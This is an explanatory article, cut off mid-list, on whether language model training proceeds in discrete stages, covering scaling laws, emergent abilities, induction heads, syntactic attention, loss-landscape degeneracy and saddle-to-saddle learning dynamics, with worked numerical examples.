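# Does language model training proceed in discrete stages, and how are the units of capability identified?

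## What would it mean for a language model to learn in stages?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it by starting from random numerical settings and adjusting them over many thousands of small steps until the model predicts real text well. Researchers usually track training by the average loss, which measures prediction error over a large sample of text and falls smoothly. Particular abilities, however, can appear abruptly. For instance, a model may show no sign of being able to complete a repeated sequence and then acquire the ability within a short window of training. Researchers have not settled whether this contrast means that training has discrete stages, or how to tell what a model acquired in each.

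Whether language models learn in stages affects how well developers can predict new abilities, watch for them during training or steer which ones a model acquires. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose tracking simple skills to see whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the loss fall 11% faster by changing the training data according to when pieces of text become learnable.

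### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model takes the preceding text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often around 50,000 of them. Consider this unfinished sentence, treating each word as one token:

*Marta gave Paul a book, and Paul thanked*

The next token is "Marta". To predict it well, a model must apply a grammatical rule and copy a name. The rule is that "thanked" needs an object, which excludes most of the vocabulary but still allows "her", "the" and every name. To choose "Marta", the model must copy the name from earlier in the sentence that isn't "Paul".

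A *token in context* is a token to be predicted, together with the text before it. The *token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. The numbers in the following example are invented but plausible. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on "Marta". If the grammatical rule raises the probability to 1 in 100, the loss drops to 4.6. If copying then raises it to 9 in 10, the loss drops to 0.1. The average loss is the mean token loss over a test sample.

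A language model may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes them by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

To study this process afterwards, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Much of the work uses Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each set as having 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Because the later checkpoints are so far apart, a change that looks instantaneous late in a Pythia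 run may have taken several hundred steps.

Most current language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text and carries information forward from the positions with high weights. In the example, a useful head would put most of its weight on "Marta" when the model reaches "thanked". The best-known specialized type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

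### Why the average loss looks smooth

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion (parameters are weights, here not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors). They found that the average loss falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/X^α, where X is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The exponent α is about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and at that rate halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. After a short initial period, the loss within a single training run also followed a predictable curve, with a power-law term in the number of steps.

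Later versions of the power law usually add a floor. Wang and colleagues write the loss as L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E, where *a* stands for training steps, data or model size and E is the part of the loss that no amount of *a* removes. Some floor is expected because the context doesn't fully determine the next word. "Paul thanked", for example, could just as well continue with "her". The loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so the power law is a local empirical description, not a universal theorem.

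A smooth average loss curve is weak evidence that the loss on individual tokens falls smoothly. Suppose a sample has 10,000 tokens, and the loss on each one drops by 4 in a single instant, at a different time for each token. Each drop lowers the average by only 0.0004, which is too little to see on a plot. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases an explanation of the power law on this kind of averaging.

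### Abrupt over training, or abrupt across model sizes

Reports of sudden abilities draw on two kinds of observation. Some researchers follow a single model's checkpoints through training and see an ability appear between two of them. Others compare finished models of different sizes and see an ability in the larger ones that the smaller ones lack.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the influential definition of an "emergent ability" as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On one arithmetic benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters. These results compare models of different sizes, so they do not show how fast the ability arrived during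 the training of any one model.

Jumps across model sizes may also come partly from the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 objection that accuracy and exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve steadily. For example, if a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Wei and colleagues had also found that loss improved in small models on six tasks where accuracy was still close to chance. But they considered the choice of score an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model makes only one choice. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a rising probability for the correct option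 is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, because a model could give more probability to all the options without getting better at telling the right one from the wrong ones.

Chance can also make a capability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Every training run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the initial weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models that learn the same addition task and, at each size, differ only in their seeds. At many sizes, the models split into a group that scores high on longer sums and a group that scores low. A curve that plots one run per size can therefore jump just because one model fell in the low group and the next larger one in the high group.

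Baherwani and colleagues connect the two kinds of observation. They studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never solved it, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models solved it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds. A jump in performance between model sizes can therefore reflect when models learn the task, because a small model that needed more training and one that could never learn the task both fail at the end of training.

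Within single training runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. The rise cannot be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, because probability is continuous. Baherwani and colleagues also imposed the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one. This alone recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the jump reflects a change inside the model, at least on these short tasks and in these small models.

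The question of stages is about abrupt change over training steps, which can happen without an abrupt change across model sizes, and vice versa. If every model in a family acquires an ability suddenly but well before the end of training, a comparison of the finished models shows no jump. An ability might also grow slowly throughout the training of a large model and be absent from every smaller one. The finished models would then differ sharply by size, even though no run had a sudden change.

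### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model learns in stages" can mean any of the following:

1. The whole model passes through a few stages, each a period in which one kind of change dominates, with measurable transitions between them.
2. Training consists of many small acquisitions, each of them abrupt, at different times.
3. Researchers can identify the units acquired from outside, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

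A *unit of capability*, or unit, is a piece of knowledge or skill that a model learns as a whole and uses in many predictions. The grammatical rule and the name copying in the example may be units.

Evidence for the first claim comes from measures of a model's overall behavior or internal structure. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Over training, the models' predictions came to track the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a "warmup", then a period in which the model's internal representations spread out in many directions, then one in which they consolidate along a few. The loss falls almost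 without interruption throughout.

Neither result requires a sudden event. One period could change gradually into the next as thousands of weights slowly shift, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found stages in a model of only about 3 million parameters and expected the changes in larger models to be more gradual. Stages can also apply to one task rather than the whole model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities, and finds the same phases in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A model might go through these phases while its other abilities develop on a different schedule.

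A model can learn in sudden breakthroughs without its training dividing into stages. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs happen frequently throughout training and that averaging conceals most of them. If those breakthroughs are numerous, unrelated and spread evenly over the run, no period is distinct enough to count as a stage. It is also easy to overstate how much of learning is discrete. Michaud and colleagues described the assumption that *everything* a model learns is discrete as probably their riskiest.

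Learning skills in a regular order also doesn't show that a model learns each one abruptly. Liu and colleagues date a skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold. Even an accuracy that climbs steadily from zero to 100% passes a threshold such as 50% at some checkpoint, so this method also assigns dates to skills learned gradually. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they are studying the order in which skills are learned, not how sharply accuracy rises.

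Even if the second claim is true, abrupt acquisitions may be hard to identify. Suppose the loss on "Marta" falls from 10.8 to 4.6 around step 2,000 and from 4.6 to 0.1 around step 9,000. An observer can date both drops without learning that the first came from grammar and the second from copying. Looking for other tokens whose loss fell at the same times helps only partly, because, as Kangaslahti and colleagues point out, a model may acquire two unrelated concepts at once, and the tokens that depend on them would then be grouped together.

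The third claim does not depend on the second. Michaud and colleagues looked for units in a single trained model without using its training history, and their method could in principle find a skill that had grown gradually. In a talk on the work, Michaud (2023) said the aim was to find the right things to study inside a network, whereas researchers more often start from a component or behavior they have already chosen.

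### Gradients, curvature and clusters

The methods for identifying units use a few mathematical ideas that a model with two weights can illustrate. This model uses its first weight for the grammatical rule and its second for copying.

The *loss gradient* of a token in context has one entry for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which the token's loss changes as that weight increases. In a model with two weights, if the gradient for "Marta" is (−2, −2), then raising either weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. If the multiple is 0.01, both weights rise by 0.02 and the loss falls by about 0.08.

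The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the *Hessian* describes how that slope changes from place to place. It is a table of second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Suppose its rows at one point are (5, 3) and (3, 5). An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. If the gradient at that point is zero, a step of length 0.1 along the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 8 × 0.1², or 0.04, and the same step along the second raises it by 0.01.

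The top eigenvector is thus the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, and here it involves both weights equally. Weights in real networks are rarely as specialized as these two, which is one reason to look at directions rather than single weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues collect top eigenvectors from successive checkpoints and measure how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each one. However, Hoogland and colleagues observe that the largest eigenvalues carry no information about directions in which the loss stays flat, and those directions may matter for how a model develops.

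Clustering sorts items into groups whose members resemble one another. A common measure of resemblance for gradients is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, two tokens that need only the grammatical rule might have gradients (−3, 0) and (−6, 0), and two that need only copying might have gradients (0, −2) and (0, −5). Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is 1 within each pair and 0 between tokens from different pairs. A clustering program would recover both groups without any information about grammar or names.

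"Marta", with its gradient of (−2, −2), has a similarity of 0.71 to all four, so a program that must put every token in exactly one group can't group it well. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *polygenic*, a term from genetics, and acknowledge that their clustering relies on the probably unrealistic assumption that each token depends on one unit. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the tokens separately for each direction in weight space, so "Marta" could be grouped with the grammar tokens along one direction and the copying tokens along another.

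## Which stages are visible, and could the measurement have created them?

Some changes during training are large enough to show in the average loss, even though averaging hides most changes to particular abilities. The best documented is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training and found that models of every size with more than one layer go through the same abrupt change early on.

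### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

An induction head depends on a partner head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains a surname made up of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The partner head copies information about "urs" into the position of "leys", so that position records which token came before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head compares it with the records at earlier positions, finds the match at "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

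This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second appearance, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely.

Induction heads matter because of *in-context learning*, which here means that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, as in the "Marta" example). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much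 probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. It stayed near that level for the rest of the run, whatever the size of the model.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there, a short stretch in which the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. This was the only part of the curve where progress sped up instead of slowing down. The window covers only 1–2% of training for large models, but it would still last about 1,250 steps if each step processed about 2 million tokens, the figure Michaelov and colleagues give for Pythia.

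During the window, the loss on individual tokens in the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel changed in both directions. It fell sharply on "leys" where "The Dursleys" had already appeared earlier in the text. It rose on "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A new tendency to copy earlier text would explain why the model got worse at predicting "Potter", whereas a general improvement in prediction would not.

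Olsson and colleagues also changed the model's architecture, because two changes can happen together without one causing the other. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. In their modified "smeared key" transformer, each key is a mixture of the keys at two neighboring positions, σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1), where σ(α) lies between 0 and 1 and α is learned separately for each head. A single head can then match on the preceding token without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

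The other intervention removed heads from models during testing. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately. In small models with MLP layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was weaker.

Olsson and colleagues had no such removals for their full-scale models, and only 15 checkpoints to show when those models changed. They also considered a common cause, which is that the models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, making induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

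*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict synthetic token sequences with the output of every induction head set to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that finished models rely on induction heads for one artificial task, but it doesn't show when the heads formed.

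### Attention that follows syntax

BERT-style masked language models, which predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, go through a comparable change involving grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. They tracked *syntactic attention structure*, the tendency of particular attention heads to attend to words in a particular grammatical relation.

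To measure it, Chen and colleagues used the fact that nearly every word in a sentence depends grammatically on another, called its parent. In "Paul reads old books", for example, "reads" is the parent of "books" and "books" is the parent of "old". For each type of relation, they picked the attention head whose strongest attention most often linked a word to its parent. They then counted how often these heads were right.

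In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the drop began, the syntactic attention score rose sharply and then leveled off. The loss kept falling, and a little later the model's grammar improved. Chen and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A single drop in the loss therefore included a change in internal structure followed by a change in ability.

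Chen and colleagues tested whether the ability depended on the structure by adding a term to the training loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. Suppressing this attention throughout training removed both transitions. After 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 67% on BLiMP, against 74% for ordinary models, and their loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. Guessing would score 50%, so the suppressed models had still learned a good deal of what the benchmark tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected other structures closely tied to syntactic attention.

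Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training didn't help either. It left the BLiMP score at 74% and raised the loss to 2.39. Suppressing this attention for only the first 3,000 steps worked best, with a loss of 1.75, but the advantage faded in longer runs.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern as competition between two ways of predicting hidden words. When a penalty suppressed syntactic attention, the loss had a separate break at around 6,000 steps, when the model seems to have begun relying on words farther away. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before that break, syntactic attention still appeared suddenly, and sooner than usual. After prolonged suppression, it never rose suddenly. Lifting the penalty during the break produced the worst models. Going through one transition can therefore prevent another.

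### Dividing a run by the shape of the loss landscape

Olsson and colleagues knew which structure they were looking for, as did Chen and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages without needing a prior idea of what the model was learning. At each checkpoint, they calculated a single number that measures *degeneracy*, the extent to which the weights can change without changing the loss.

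The calculation starts from the *local posterior*, a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint that favors those with low loss. If w* stands for the checkpoint's weights and ℓ(w) for the loss at weights w, then

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

Here n is the number of data samples, β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss, and γ sets how strongly it favors weights close to w*. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is estimated from the average loss under this distribution:

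λ = nβ·(average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)).

Two models with two weights each, *a* and *b*, illustrate what the LLC measures. Let nβ be 100 and let γ be too small to matter. If the loss is a² + b², moving away from the minimum in any direction increases the loss. The average loss under the local posterior is 0.01, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is just a², changing *b* has no effect on it. The average loss is then 0.005, so the LLC is 0.5. A lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape, which Hoogland and colleagues also interpret as a simpler model.

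The exact definition of the LLC, λ, uses the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks toward zero, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a² + b², the region is a disk of area πε, so λ is 1. For a², it is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 0.5. For a² + b⁴, λ is 0.75. The last two losses have the same Hessian at the minimum but different LLCs, so the LLC depends on more than curvature.

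Real models have too many weights to calculate the average exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by taking many small, noisy gradient steps around each checkpoint and recording the loss along the way. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one. The estimates were still stable when γ was large enough to keep the sampling close to the checkpoint.

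The reason to expect stages in this number comes from Bayesian inference, in which a learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After n samples, the distribution concentrates in the region where n·ℓ + λ·log n is lowest, where ℓ is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. At 5,000 samples the totals are 2,585 and 2,620, so the distribution favors the first region, which is simpler. At 20,000 samples they are 10,099 and 9,998, so it favors the second, which is more accurate. A region's probability falls exponentially as its total rises, so the switch, near 9,100 samples, is abrupt.

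Hoogland and colleagues used the theory only as an analogy, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. They reasoned from it that a model might pause near one solution before moving to another, so they placed the stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve. They trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters, with two attention layers and no MLP layers, for 50,000 steps. The plateaus divided the run into five stages, labeled LM1 to LM5. They then used separate measures to find what changed in each stage.

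| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It begins to use information about position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads, the partners of induction heads, develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
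| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction mechanism had already begun to exchange information during LM2, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or in the model's predictions. A transition can therefore look sudden even after a long period of internal change.

The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler while acquiring a new mechanism. But in the Bayesian example, the switch raises the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues know of no theory that explains the fall. They found similar divisions in runs with other random seeds, but they do not claim that the five stages are universal.

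The method can use a plateau to mark where LM5 starts, but the plateau doesn't show what the model learns during that stage, which takes up about two-thirds of the run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later followed the same model through the same stages using susceptibilities, which measure how the model's components respond to particular kinds of data.

### Slower changes across many models

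Hoogland and colleagues' model is tiny, but larger ones also learn simple word statistics first. Michaelov and colleagues compared the predictions of models with up to 12 billion parameters to n-gram probabilities. A word's n-gram probability is how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words in a body of text, so its 1-gram probability is its overall frequency. As training progressed, the models' predictions most closely matched 1-gram probabilities, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest they tested.

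To separate these influences, they predicted each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding text. They found three behavioral phases. The influence of frequency rises sharply in the first phase, then falls in the second as the influence of 5-grams grows. In the third, both begin to level off.

These three simple quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions when the influence of frequency peaked. The share then fell, most of all in the largest models, which were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The largest models were probably learning patterns that none of the three quantities captures.

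The phases also appeared in Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, so they are less likely to depend on how transformers work. The evidence for these designs is narrower because Michaelov and colleagues tested only one size of each (130 million parameters for Mamba and 169 million for RWKV). Those runs also ended at about 2 billion tokens, before Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve sharply in their transformers.

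The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one entered them later. A developer could expect this order but couldn't tell from a model's size when each phase would begin.

Researchers have also looked for stages in a model's internal representations. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a *crosscoder*, a tool that breaks down the internal activity of several checkpoints into one shared list of features. A feature is a direction in that activity that tends to respond to a recognizable pattern, such as a particular word or a plural noun. Because the checkpoints share one list, researchers can see when a feature appears and how it changes.

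Ge and colleagues found that most features began to form around one point in training, and that features for more complex patterns came later. They distinguish a statistical learning phase from the feature learning phase that follows it. They also traced causal links between the features and performance on tasks, which is stronger evidence than a match in timing.

A model can keep changing internally after an ability seems complete. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints and finds that features specific to single tokens give way to features for whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy has leveled off. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this change. Crosscoders also miss some information, since replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by up to 0.2, and by around 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in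 training.

### How a score can turn steady progress into a jump

Anyone who claims that an ability appears suddenly has to address the objection that all-or-nothing scores create jumps. Wei and colleagues had argued that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, applied the objection to the unpredictability of these abilities as well as their sharpness.

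Suppose a family of models adds large numbers and must produce a ten-digit answer. Every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on each digit, which is a smooth power law. If the loss on a digit is L, the model gives the correct digit a probability of e^(−L). A model that samples its digits therefore gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L). The figures below are invented.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
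|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Accuracy per digit more than doubles between the first two models, yet both would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. Between the third model and the last, accuracy per digit rises by less than half, while whole-answer accuracy rises from 2% to 61%. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appeared at a relative size of about 1,000. The arithmetic is the same if the rows are successive checkpoints of one model, so all-or-nothing scoring can also create an apparent transition during training.

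Larger models got steadily more digits right in the addition problems that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that they found no emergent abilities under most of the scores used in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in vision models.

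The survey questions whether emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different score. It notes that Schaeffer and colleagues set a demanding threshold for counting a result as emergent, which would reduce the number of cases they found. Their argument also shows only that a score can create a jump, not that it created every jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside models.

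### Which transitions survive the objection

The induction-head transition is not an artifact of the metrics, because the loss and the measure of in-context learning both use continuous probabilities. A steady improvement in those probabilities could not have produced the bump in the loss curve.

The objection applied more strongly to syntactic attention, because Chen and colleagues' two main scores both count correct answers. Both transitions remained clear when they repeated the analysis with continuous scores. For attention, they measured the weight on the grammatically related word, whether or not it was the largest weight. For BLiMP, they measured the share of probability given to the acceptable sentence in each pair.

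Chen and colleagues also checked whether the choice of horizontal axis made the transitions look abrupt. If each training step changed the weights more during a transition, slow learning would look fast on a plot against steps. They therefore replotted their results against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point and the total distance the weights had traveled. The transitions were still abrupt on all three plots.

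However, their method for dating a transition can't establish that one happened, because it picks the point where a curve's slope increases most. Even a gently bending curve has such a point. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the curves and the steep fall in the loss.

The objection doesn't apply to the LLC curve used to identify the 3-million-parameter model's five stages, but the researchers' choices still affect how many stages they count. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time and count a plateau where the slope falls below a small threshold. A different threshold might merge two stages or split one. The first four stages have independent support because other measures changed at about the same times. The fifth stage, LM5, has no such support, so it may be just the remainder of the run.

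The objection also doesn't apply to Michaelov and colleagues' phases, because they are based on continuous log-probabilities. But these phases could arise without a sudden event. If a model steadily learned to use more of the preceding text, its match with each length of sequence would still peak in turn.

The crosscoder results don't depend on scored answers, but they may have their own threshold, because a crosscoder describes a model's activity using only a few active features at a time. A pattern that had been growing slowly might be included only once it was strong enough. The clustering of so many features around one point still suggests a sudden change, but it is weaker evidence than the bump in the loss.

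A transition can also be real in one training run without being necessary. Chen and colleagues suggest that abrupt breakthroughs may result from poor training settings and would vanish with a better architecture or optimizer. Changing the score could not reveal this, so researchers would have to retrain the model with different settings and check whether the transition still occurs.

A smooth loss curve can also hide transitions. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss declined gradually after the break at around 6,000 steps. They then tested how well the model predicted hidden words in passages of various lengths. Its predictions improved in separate bursts, first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones, but none of these bursts was visible in the average loss.

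## How can many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve?

Averaging can hide small drops in the loss, but it doesn't explain why a network that changes in tiny steps would learn anything abruptly. It also doesn't explain why the drops would add up to a power law instead of some other smooth curve.

### Why a single gain can be abrupt

A network with two weights is enough to produce an abrupt gain. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is s times the input. The loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

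dw₁/dt = w₂·(s − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = w₁·(s − w₁w₂)

The rate for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. While both weights are close to zero, neither moves much, even though the error is at its largest. Growth in one weight speeds up the other, so progress accelerates until little error remains. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

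From a small starting value u₀, the product follows an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

A smaller starting value u₀ lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, u takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and another 2.2 to reach 90%. With u₀ = 0.000001, u takes 5.8 units to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2. A network with a single weight w has no plateau, because w changes at a rate of s − w, which is greatest at the start.

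Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks with many inputs and outputs, one hidden layer and no nonlinear operations. Such a network can learn many patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. Each pattern has its own S-shaped curve, and s is the pattern's strength in the training data. The time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to s, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example above, a pattern with s = 1 is half learned after 3.5 units of time, and one with s = 0.5 after 6.2.

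The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights, including some with a nonlinear hidden layer. The networks' learning curves stayed reasonably close to the exact solution, but the researchers warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

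### From one plateau to the next

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the explanation to other kinds of network. A *saddle* is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Gradient descent slows near a saddle and speeds up after leaving it, so a run that passes several saddles has a loss curve with several plateaus.

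Larger networks have such points because they contain the solutions of smaller ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its lowest possible loss. Adding a second neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged. In many architectures, the new neuron's gradient is also zero, because changing only its incoming weights or only its outgoing weights still has no effect on the output. The larger network is therefore stationary at the smaller network's best solution, even though using the second neuron could lower the loss.

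Zhang and colleagues also showed that a large network can behave like a small one for a long time. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one neuron. Training can then move from a saddle where the network effectively uses one neuron to one where it uses two, and so on. The same reasoning applies to attention heads.

The architecture determines what keeps the network close to this path. In a linear network, the strongest pattern grows exponentially faster than the others. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, a head that starts slightly stronger outgrows the others. For example, if the strengths of two heads obey dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.008, the stronger head reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the other has reached only 0.04.

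This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the initial one from linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding heads also shortened them in linear self-attention, because the best starting values were closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both architectures.

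The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although some deeper ones behaved similarly in simulations. Zhang and colleagues think that even some two-layer networks, such as those with the tanh activation function, probably don't follow this path in general. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot proved a related result in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* for deep networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Along the best route away from the first saddle, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is guaranteed to be at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is only a factor of 2 in the 16th layer.

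These results show that gradient descent can produce abrupt gains without any threshold in the data or the scoring, but not that it does so in a language model, which may have dozens of layers and many patterns of nearly equal strength.

### Adding up the gains

Michaud and colleagues started from abrupt gains and worked out what they would add up to. Their quantization model has three main assumptions:

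1. Predicting text depends on a list of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. At any moment, a model has either learned a given quantum or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
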